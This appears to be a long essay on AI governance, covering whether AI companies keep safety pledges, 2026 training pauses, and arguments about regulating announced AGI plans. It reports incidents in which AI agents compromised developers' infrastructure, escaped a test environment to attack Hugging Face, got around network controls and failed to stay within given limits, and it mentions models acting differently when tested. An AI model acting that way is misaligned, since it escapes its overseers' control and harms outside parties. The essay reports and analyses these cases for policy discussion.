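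Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to the promised 20 per cent and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. The promise included a percentage and a period, but OpenAI didn't publish how much computing power it had or how much the team used, so outsiders learned about the shortfall only when people left and talked. The promised amount would also have become a smaller part of OpenAI's total over time, because it was a share of what the company had secured by mid-2023.

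In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic said the policy implicitly required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with its own safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

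Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended. Second, it said that American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, it said that no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. A report by the research organisation RAND had described the highest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible". An Anthropic executive told Time that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

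The old rules also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe this as part of the company's case for the change and largely accept that case. They still think dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They were less worried than some other critics because they had already thought the company was unlikely ever to pause.

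The old policy also allowed exceptions. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. The second let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but that people could easily get the impression that the company was binding itself. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely believe that it broke its commitments.

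The critics have the stronger argument, at least about the pledge's value as a signal. As Williams and Freund note, Anthropic failed to correct the impression that the pledge was binding. It therefore had a reputation for having bound itself, even though a footnote left it free to depart from the pledge.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It replaced the pledge with promises to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. These promises are easier to keep, so keeping them will be weaker evidence of caution, but outsiders can at least see whether the reports appear.

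### What the compliance studies found

Individual promises may not be typical. In 2023, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored the 16 companies that had signed. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements by discussion.

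The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple, which signed a year later than most of the others, scored lowest with 13. The companies with the best-known AGI plans did better than the rest. They were also among the first to sign, and Wang and colleagues suspect that their business practices already fitted the commitments.

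The details are more useful than the averages. Every company reported what its models could do, which is also advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government. No company got the point for helping citizens understand the technology. On protecting unreleased model weights from theft, 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper gives the average for that commitment as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 in another, and the company scores it reports fit the lower figure.)

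Wang and colleagues counted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, so a company that protected its weights well but published nothing about it would have scored zero for that. But many companies got full marks for watermarking audio and images because they made no models that produce either. The study also can't show whether a company acted because of its promise or would have done the same without it.

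The next large set of promises came at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed, and four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework would state which risks the company considered intolerable and what it would do about them. The signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" in extreme cases, as quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

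The Midas Project, a watchdog group, checked the original 16 companies that February and found that most, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not done everything they had agreed to, according to a press release in Journal of Cyber Policy, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). xAI had published only a draft, which it promised to revise within three months but did not revise until August. The undated list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows 12 of the 20 companies with a framework, six without one, and two, IBM and Samsung, with something narrower.

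A company can keep its promise to publish a safety framework even if the framework promises little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest with 8, and the median was 18. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so the newness of the subject doesn't fully explain the low scores.

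The wording was a large part of the problem. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" a step as serious as pausing development, and most did not make clear who would make the final decision. Outsiders can't easily tell when a company has broken a promise like that. Stelling and colleagues scored only the companies' promises, and a company might behave better or worse than it promised.

Companies also change these documents. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared 12 pairs of successive versions from seven developers, commitment by commitment. Of the existing commitments that changed in substance, 75 per cent became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. The share falls to just under half if the 173 new commitments are also counted as changes, though a new commitment doesn't necessarily make up for a lost one.

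Zhu then checked whether each company's own account of a revision disclosed the changes. For 64 per cent of the changes, the account either didn't mention the change or mentioned only the general type of commitment, without making clear what had happened to it. For 30 per cent, the account gave no sign of the change at all. Companies were more open about improvements, failing to make clear 52 per cent of the strengthenings compared with 70 per cent of the weakenings. Google DeepMind, for example, announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels in a revision that removed the example of a doubling from its threshold for AI that speeds up research.

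Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything. His numbers are less certain than they look, because no other person coded the documents independently. He used Claude models for the first pass and the checks, although some of the documents came from Anthropic, which makes Claude. Checks by Claude models that had not seen his codes changed the rates by only a few points, but those models might share the same blind spots.

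None of these studies tests whether a company would keep the most important promise, to stop if a model were too dangerous. That could be tested only if a company reached that point and outsiders found out. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), companies define safety for themselves, judge whether they have met their own standards and don't have to justify their judgment to anyone. It also notes that several had delayed or restricted releases because of their own evaluations.

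### The pauses of 2026

The largest acts of restraint so far came in 2026. In April, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was skilled at cyberattacks. *The Deferral Trap*, from the University of Maryland, recounts that Anthropic gave selected partners access so they could strengthen their defences. Anthropic gave up revenue from its most capable model at the time, but also got a good deal of publicity for how powerful the model was.

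OpenAI paused some of its training that summer after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On 20 July it shut down part of its training system, which it later restored with tighter restrictions. It also stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. On 7 August it placed further restrictions on Astra because early evidence suggested that the model might have critical cyber capabilities.

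OpenAI gave up less under these August restrictions than it seemed to. It reported that the computing power used for Astra-class models in the affected work fell by a further 59.2 per cent over the following week. Other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed computing power, so the total hardly changed. A restriction that lets a company move its chips to another project is weak evidence that the company is willing to slow down. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing these figures, since its announcement would have looked better without them.

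In September, OpenAI said it was pausing training and other work on its most capable models after an agent got around its network controls, and that it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits it was given. Withholding a flagship model weeks before its planned release is probably the most expensive thing OpenAI has done for safety, because it delays income and gives rivals time to catch up.

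In February, Anthropic dropped a pledge under which, as far as the public knows, it had never paused training. It then paused or delayed training twice that year. In the summer, it paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks after finding that its models had broken into outside systems during tests. In November, it announced that it would delay pretraining a new model by at least six weeks.

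So Anthropic's written promise was a poor guide to when it would stop. Incidents were a better guide, since most pauses followed the discovery that a company's models had attacked someone or slipped past its controls. Outside pressure may also have contributed, since by the autumn both companies were dealing with the FTC and Anthropic was about to sell shares. In some cases, the companies may have held back because they were asked to. OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 in June, reportedly at the US government's request, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

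All the pauses were also partial or short. The companies say none of them can slow down much alone, because the others would carry on and the world would be no safer. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept this and add that investors have already committed money in the expectation of speed, which increases the pressure not to slow down. The companies' explanation is plausible, but a company that didn't want to slow down would give it too.

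Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that nobody should believe in a company's power to stop until someone has used that power or tested it in front of an independent observer. OpenAI and Anthropic have now used theirs, mostly without an observer. That could change, because in September Amodei promised to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic, and Altman promised to match him. This promise is better than most because the evaluators will know whether they received the access and can presumably complain if they didn't.

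### Which parts of a plan predict conduct

Companies' announcements have been most reliable about the general direction of their work. OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and xAI all said they would pursue very capable AI, and they have spent enormous sums doing so. Their spending was better evidence of that aim than their statements. Near-term goals for a company's own research, such as OpenAI's planned AI research intern, have some predictive value, but predicted dates for AGI have had very little.

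Companies keep safety promises more reliably when they have to give up little to do so. They mostly publish the reports and test results they promised, though often late, and more readily when the contents are flattering. They are much less dependable when keeping a promise would use up scarce chips or let a competitor get ahead, as with OpenAI's promise to its superalignment team and Anthropic's pledge to pause. Meta's promise of openness also weakened as its models became more valuable.

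The evidence for all this is thin. Only about five companies have a long enough record to judge, and they are hardly independent cases, because they copy one another, hire one another's staff and react to the same events. Only two expensive safety promises have had a clear outcome, and each came from a different company. The training pauses all fell within about five months, and outsiders can't tell what either company would have done without the incidents that preceded the pauses. No company has yet had to choose between finishing a system it believes is AGI and stopping because it isn't safe, though the companies' AGI plans imply that they eventually will.

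## Is an announced aim a good reason to treat a developer differently?

A large developer's plan to build AGI is fairly good evidence of what it is trying to do, but weak evidence of how carefully it will do it. Some people think this is reason enough to scrutinise a company as soon as it announces such a plan. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superior alien civilisation emailing to warn that it would arrive in 30 to 50 years, and humanity replying with an out-of-office message. His point was that people would panic at such news, yet they had hardly reacted to the prospect of machines more intelligent than themselves.

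### The argument from risk

The case for responding to a plan rests on four premises:

1. Intention: the company means to build AGI.
2. Means: it has the money, chips and staff to try, or can get them.
3. Danger: AGI could cause a catastrophe, and the company says so itself.
4. Timing: people can control a technology more easily before it exists than after.

If all four are true, waiting for the finished system wastes the period in which a response would do most good.

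A company's aim matters less than it seems to, because a company that only wanted a better coding assistant could still train a dangerous model. The aim mainly helps outsiders predict what the company will do next. For example, a developer that wants AGI probably won't stop improving its models when its products are good enough to sell.

A plan is serious only if whoever announces it has the means to carry it out. The aliens in Russell's thought experiment can presumably cross interstellar space, so their email saying they are coming to Earth deserves an answer. A start-up that says on its website that it plans to build AGI has shown no comparable ability.

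Much of the evidence that this technology could be dangerous comes from its developers. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that, given "the possibility of existential risk, we can't just be reactive". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports Amodei's warning of a "real danger" that superhuman AI will do civilisation-level damage unless people intervene quickly and wisely. Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and on its safety committee, puts the chance of an AI takeover at about even if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reproduces the lectures in which he gave this estimate, speaking for himself. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are more pessimistic. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025)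 argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, whichever company built it.

These warnings are judgements, and no experiment has measured the probability of catastrophe. But a developer that has published one can hardly claim later that nobody could have foreseen the harm, and it is fair to ask what the developer is doing about the danger.

The answer may differ from one company to the next. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it, rather than being fixed. Those choices include how carefully developers train a model and whether they will hold it back. If he is right, regulators most need to know how a company intends to pursue AGI, which its stated plan usually leaves out.

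The premise about timing comes from a dilemma David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Amodei makes a similar point about speed in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree. In four years, he writes, AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A legislature that waits for clear evidence of harm might pass its law several generations of models too late.

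But the argument for early control uses only half of Collingridge's dilemma. The other half is that regulators know too little about a technology early on to predict its effects. A legislature that had responded to OpenAI's Charter in 2018 would have looked at the company's best-known projects of that year, which included a robot hand and software that played a video game, and would probably have written rules for the wrong kinds of system. So the dilemma is a good argument for early measures that gather information and are easy to undo, but a weaker one for detailed rules about a system nobody has seen.

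### The argument from consent

Someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely may still object that a few companies have no right to expose everyone else to a grave risk in pursuit of a goal the others never agreed to. Russell has compared AI developers to people playing Russian roulette with everyone on Earth, without permission. Refusing to buy the product would not protect people, because the danger would reach even those who had never used it. On this view, everyone exposed to the risk should have a say in whether anyone pursues the goal.

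The announcement matters more in this argument than in the argument from risk, because people can't debate a goal they haven't heard of. It also comes while the goal can still be abandoned.

OpenAI accepted part of this in 2023, when Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that the governance of the most powerful systems needed strong public oversight and that people around the world should democratically decide the "bounds and defaults" of AI. They didn't yet know how to arrange this. Under their proposal, the public would set limits on how the systems behave, but OpenAI had already decided to build them, partly because it thought trying to stop superintelligence would be difficult and "unintuitively risky".

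Some researchers who dislike talk of AGI also want affected people to help choose the goal of AI research. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that definitions of AGI contain value judgments. OpenAI's definition, for example, puts economically valuable work first, and a patient or a teacher might have chosen differently. The researchers argue that many AGI proponents imagine systems that serve countless communities, but hardly any of those communities help decide what to build.

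It is hard to say what consent would require. If everyone had to agree, one person could veto anything. Societies already let people drive cars and open factories without asking each neighbour. A legislative vote is more workable, but the American Congress doesn't represent the Kenyans or Indonesians whom an American company's AGI might affect. Delaying AGI would also harm people who hadn't agreed to the delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The argument from consent therefore supports making a public decision about AGI, but it doesn't show what that decision should be.

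### Is it only marketing?

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has long argued that talk of AGI serves the companies that use it. Its report *Artificial Power* (2025) calls AGI "the argument to end all arguments". A company that promises to cure diseases and remake the economy can dismiss questions about what its products do to jobs, privacy or electricity supplies today. If regulators then treat the promise as an emergency, they confirm to investors that the product must be extraordinarily powerful.

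The companies' timing encourages this suspicion. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that within two weeks, both companies warned that AI was advancing faster than regulation, released their most powerful models yet and filed confidentially to sell shares. Quartz read Amodei's January 2026 essay as both a threat assessment and "a positioning statement".

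A commercial motive doesn't make a plan false, however, and a company gains much more from some responses than from others. An invitation to a summit flatters its chief executive. A demand for its training plans takes up its lawyers' time and may quickly reveal that it has no serious plan and the announcement was only marketing.

People with less to gain from selling AI have also given these warnings. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, saying that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", and that Bilal Chughtai, a former Google DeepMind researcher, said days later that AI could kill everyone. Resigning is a greater sacrifice than writing an essay, so it shows that they meant the warning, though not that they were right.

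AI Now's complaint about distraction is harder to answer. A consumer agency with a small technical staff can't study every forecast about superintelligence and also investigate chatbots that harm teenagers. Its response to AGI plans has to leave staff enough time for its other work.

### Is AGI too vague to act on?

In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that policymakers should not act differently because a company declares that it has built AGI or is about to. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which everyone could see had worked and which affected the world at once. They argue that AGI has no comparable moment, because no particular level of ability marks a break and a new technology takes decades to spread through an economy, as electricity did.

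Kapoor and Narayanan also distinguish capability from power. Capability is how well a system performs tasks, while power is what people let it do, such as spending money or running experiments without supervision. People could build a very capable system and still keep it under control. They expect businesses to have strong incentives to supervise AI adequately, with regulation to back up those incentives where necessary.

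The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 supports the distinction but makes Kapoor and Narayanan's expectation look optimistic. OpenAI's agents did their damage from a test environment, without AI first having to spread through the economy. OpenAI had given the agents their tools and a faulty enclosure, so the failure was partly one of power in Kapoor and Narayanan's sense. The company also failed to supervise the agents properly, despite having strong commercial reasons to do so.

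Kapoor and Narayanan, two leading sceptics of AGI, accept that they could be wrong about recursive self-improvement, so they want early warning systems for it. Outsiders can't build these without information from inside the developers. A company that has announced plans to automate its own research, as OpenAI has, is an obvious one to ask. So even these sceptics have a use for the part of an AGI plan that concerns automating research, though not for the AGI label.

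Blili-Hamelin and colleagues direct their version of the objection at researchers. They describe six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse. One is the illusion of consensus, in which people use the same word and assume they share a goal. Another is generality debt, in which people use a system's supposed generality to put off deciding what it is for. They warn that when a goal is vague, developers can pursue their own version of it while outsiders assume it means something else.

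Their main remedy is to demand specific goals, and a regulator could do the same. The word "AGI" is vague, but a regulator can ask about a company's budget, its next training run and the tests it will use to judge progress without settling what the word means.

### Aims or capabilities?

Many people would rather have regulators look at what a model can do and how its owner uses it, because an aim does no harm until someone acts on it. The American government did this in June 2026. Observer's *Inside Cohere’s $20 Billion Sovereignty Bet, With Co-Founder Nick Frosst* (2026) describes a letter in which the Commerce Department, citing national security, barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic shut both models off for all users. According to BetaKit's *Cohere sees “huge” inbound after the US blocks Anthropic’s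 latest models*, the government gave no specific details of its concern, and Anthropic guessed that officials had learned of a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Nothing in either account suggests that Anthropic's ambitions influenced the decision.

The people who most fear superintelligence also tend to propose regulating capability or computing power, regardless of what a company says it is building. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever proposed in 2023 that an international body should inspect any project above a threshold of capability or computing resources, and that smaller companies should be exempt. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty that would bar anyone from running more than a handful of advanced chips without monitoring.

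One drawback of using capabilities as a trigger is that developers can measure them only after training a model. By then the model may already have done harm during testing, or may have learned to behave differently when it notices a test. The Commerce Department's order shows another problem with acting late, since customers around the world had come to rely on models that became unavailable in one evening. Computing power can serve as an earlier trigger, because a company has to order chips and electricity before it can train anything. A stated aim may come earlier still. Officials can use it to decide where to look before there is anything to measure, but once they have measurements, they should give those much more weight.

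### Candour, silence and foreign rivals

If saying "AGI" attracts regulation, companies will use another term. Anthropic already prefers "powerful AI", and Meta has changed its term once without any legal pressure. A rule that also counted a company's warnings against it would do more damage, because developers that spoke frankly about danger would face more scrutiny than those that kept quiet. The danger premise relies heavily on such warnings, so it would be especially bad to write into a statute.

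Companies have reasons to keep announcing their plans, since they want to recruit researchers who care about the goal and must tell investors what the money is for. But they could do both in private. It would be better to attach any burdensome duty to something hard to hide, such as a very large training run, than to the announcement. A company would then gain little by changing how it describes its aim.

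A duty based on computing power would also apply to developers that never announce a plan to build AGI, or that reject the goal, if they train at the same scale as those that do. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, says that AGI isn't on the map. Cohere sells language models to banks, governments and other customers, and its merger with the German firm Aleph Alpha values the combined company at about $20 billion. A duty based on stated aims would leave Cohere out however capable its models became.

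A different objection concerns foreign rivals. Stan (2026), in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*, quotes the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that "we cannot lose our lead to the Chinese". Bessent also warned that Chinese models can be 80 or 90 per cent as powerful as American ones but come without guardrails. Any American rule would mostly miss Chinese developers, whether it depended on aims, chips or test results. The objection is therefore a much stronger argument against slowing American companies down than against making them answer questions.

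Amodei proposes restricting China's access to advanced chips while seeking some international coordination, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Yudkowsky and Soares would include China in their treaty. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that the race matters as much as Bessent thinks, because a lead of a few months means little if AI takes decades to change an economy. Anyone who accepts their reasons for ignoring announcements of AGI therefore has less reason to worry about losing the race to build it.

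### Free speech

In the United States, a law that applied only to companies that publicly declared an AGI plan would raise a First Amendment problem. The Supreme Court held in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015) that a law that singles out speech for its topic or message must be narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. Few laws meet that standard. If two companies did identical work and only one announced an AGI plan, the law would cover only that company, and a judge would want to know why the government hadn't regulated the work instead.

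A legislature can avoid most of this by regulating the work and using the announcement as evidence. In *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993), the Supreme Court said that the First Amendment allows courts to use a person's words to prove motive or intent. A law could require reports from companies "developing" certain systems, and a regulator could quote a chief executive's keynote to show that the law covers the company.

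Compulsory disclosure raises a separate question, because the Constitution also limits the government's power to make people speak. Courts are fairly lenient when the government requires a business to state plain facts about what it sells, but stricter when it requires opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California had probably gone too far in requiring social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. By analogy, asking a developer how much computing power it will use is legally safer than asking how likely it thinks human extinction is, and would produce a more useful answer.

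### The call for limits and the charge of a cartel

These arguments became a public dispute in the autumn of 2026. In July, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 AI workers had asked for Washington's help with a plan to slow down. On 12 September Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He said AI was starting to speed up its own development, and he feared that a more capable version of the Hugging Face swarm could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within six to twelve months.

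Amodei and Altman both promised to admit outside evaluators. Amodei also proposed common standards and limits on the rate of progress for developers in democratic countries, followed by coordination with authoritarian governments. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

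Others rejected the premise. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a conference in Los Angeles on 14 September that predictions of humanity's destruction were irresponsible and "not grounded on science", The Straits Times reports. President Trump called the warnings "hoaxes" and rejected new federal rules. Bessent criticised "alarmism without solutions" and said the people at the laboratories had to accept responsibility for the risks. When an interviewer mentioned executives who wanted regulation, he said they should slow down.

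Huang has a point about the forecasts. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) makes the same complaint about Amodei's forecast of six to twelve months, which he doesn't explain. But investigators documented the July attack in detail, which provides some evidence for the concern behind the forecast. Huang also has a financial interest in avoiding a slowdown, since it would reduce his company's chip sales.

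Bessent's reply has some merit, because nothing stops Anthropic from slowing down alone. The companies answer that their rivals would carry on, and that an agreement to slow down together might be illegal. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, largely confirms the legal difficulty, explaining that a court could see a joint slowdown as competitors agreeing to restrict output or innovation, and that existing exemptions give only partial protection. Amodei has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver, but some lawmakers, regulators and smaller companies have questioned it, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

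Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, called the idea "a cartel by any other name" in *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, which Cohere published the day after Amodei's essay. His best example is the credit-rating industry. In 1975 the SEC designated three firms whose ratings counted under its rules and, according to Gomez, never published criteria for how others could qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still only three. The companies whose bonds these firms rated also paid them, and the firms later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. Gomez fears the same problems with evaluators that the largest AI companies help choose.

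The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* gives this fear some support by reporting that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. Il Foglio sees a standard way of raising rivals' costs, since a restriction that Anthropic accepts voluntarily becomes an advantage only when the state imposes it on competitors less able to bear it.

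Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, thinks the executives are too competitive to form a cartel, and that Zuckerberg in particular would not want to join one. This is somewhat reassuring, but a rule can favour large companies even if their executives detest one another. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" but still set out a way for the companies to hold safety talks.

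Gomez's own position is the most helpful reply, because he isn't against rules. In 2023 he dismissed debates about human extinction as an "absurd use of our time", according to Mollman (2023), in *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction ‘absurd use’*. By September 2026 he was saying that AI needed guardrails and that the dispute was over who wrote them. Karadeglia and Lord (2026), in *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*, report that he wanted the public and governments to find the solutions, in consultation with industry. (He also praised Trump for opposing self-regulation, although Trump was opposing new federal rules as well.)

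His objection therefore counts against letting companies with AGI plans write the rules, and in favour of having someone else scrutinise them. Regulation could still burden newcomers, since a reporting duty that costs Anthropic very little could consume a start-up's legal budget. Exempting developers below a high threshold of computing power would avoid most of this problem. Gomez also has a commercial interest, because Cohere sells itself as an alternative to the big American developers. Its chief AI officer reported a "huge number" of enquiries after the June order against Anthropic.

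### Three kinds of response

Much of the disagreement arises because people treat every response to an AGI plan as a restriction. Officials could respond in three different ways, and the arguments support some more strongly than others.

| Response | What it might involve | What has to be true | What the announcement adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying attention | Reading the plan, asking for a meeting, watching chip orders | The company may be serious and might get the means | A name to watch |
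| Requiring information | Compulsory answers about training plans, tests and safeguards | The company has the means, serious harm is plausible, and learning about it early helps | Some of the questions to ask |
| Restricting the work | Delaying, limiting or forbidding a training run | Serious harm is likely enough to outweigh the benefits lost, early action is necessary, and the restriction wouldn't just move the danger elsewhere | Very little |

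Paying attention to a developer because of its announced aim needs so little justification that most of the objections don't apply. It doesn't punish candour or raise a constitutional problem, and officials can do it without knowing what AGI is. Its main drawback is that it takes staff time AI Now would rather they spent on present harms.

Requiring information needs more justification, because complying takes time and may expose trade secrets, but it doesn't depend on agreement about the probability of extinction. Officials need to know how developers work if Amodei is right that the danger depends on it, and better information is also the remedy if Huang is right that the warnings are unscientific. Collingridge's dilemma supports this response most clearly, since requiring information reduces ignorance while change is still easy. A company's intention to build AGI hardly matters in deciding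 who must provide information, because its computing power is a good enough guide.

Information is a limited safeguard, because a company could answer every question accurately and still be careless. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in the autumn of 2026 and said that people needed to look beyond specific rules or new laws to the companies' culture. Zvi agrees in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, and argues that people determined to game a set of rules will always succeed.

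A developer's announced aim adds almost nothing to the case for restricting its work. That case requires strong versions of the premises about danger and timing, plus some reason to think the restriction would make people safer. Yudkowsky and Soares believe a general argument about superintelligence establishes all of this. If they are right, the restriction should apply to everyone with enough chips, whatever they have announced. If the danger depends on each developer's practices, officials need evidence about those practices.

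The argument from consent gives a different reason for the second and third responses. People need information about a goal before they can agree to it. And if a legislature decided its citizens didn't want AGI, it could forbid it without first proving that AGI would probably kill them, much as a town can refuse a safe airport. The legislature would still have to define what it was forbidding.

### Two test cases

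Suppose a start-up with five employees and no computing power announces that it will build AGI, while a large company trains models as capable as anyone's and says nothing about its goals. A rule based on announcements would cover the start-up but not the large company.

To see how bad that result would be, suppose the start-up has one chance in 10,000 of ever building AGI, even though its founders are entirely sincere, while the silent company has one chance in 20, whether or not it is trying. The silent company is then 500 times as likely to build AGI.

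A start-up that announces this aim deserves a little attention, because it can acquire the means to pursue it quickly. xAI had no record as a developer when Musk announced it, yet it had its Memphis data centre the following year. The announcement gave useful early warning to anyone who took it seriously, because everyone knew that Musk could raise the money. If a start-up's founder is unknown, the attention can wait until the company signs a large contract for chips.

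A company that keeps its aim quiet should have to give the same information as a competitor that talks publicly about building superintelligence. Evidence that justified restricting one of them would justify restricting the other. Officials can find the quiet company through its employees or its orders for chips and electricity, but they can't learn that way what it is trying to build, and the public can't object to a goal it doesn't know about. The duty to report therefore shouldn't depend on whether a developer has announced its aim, but a frontier developer that hasn't done so should have to state its aim in the report.

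## How has the public responded to AGI plans?

Under the argument from consent, everyone AGI could endanger should have a say in whether anyone builds it. Nobody has held a vote on that question. The nearest substitutes are a few polls about building superintelligence, some open letters and the American election of November 2026, in which local data centres were on the ballot.

### Polls about the goal

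Groups that want stricter rules paid for the earliest polls on this subject. In September 2023 YouGov surveyed 1,118 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation. Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* reported that 63 per cent of voters wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence. Two years later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants to prohibit superintelligence, commissioned a more detailed survey, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025).

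The AI Policy Institute revisited this issue in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Most of the survey's questions required people to choose between two policies, each shown with the strongest objection to it.

On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The firm Data for Progress polled likely voters on the bill, and Common Dreams reported the results in *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. A few days later the research firm Public First ran a survey for Politico. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) summarises that survey.

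| Sponsor or pollster | Sample and date | What people had to decide | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, 29 September to 5 October 2025 | How companies should develop "superhuman AI", if at all | 30% never; 34% only once it is shown to be safe and controllable; 16% through normal business or as fast as possible |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, published June 2026 | Required safety standards, or an outright ban on more powerful systems | 66% standards; 21% ban |
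| AI Policy Institute | The same survey | A temporary ban, or no regulation | 63% ban; 17% no regulation |
| Data for Progress | More than 1,300 likely voters, published 9 September 2026 | Whether to support the Sanders and Casar bill | 68% support; 25% oppose |
| Politico | 2,064 US adults, 13 to 15 September 2026 | Pause development to reduce the risks, or continue | 48% pause; 31% continue; 22% don't know |

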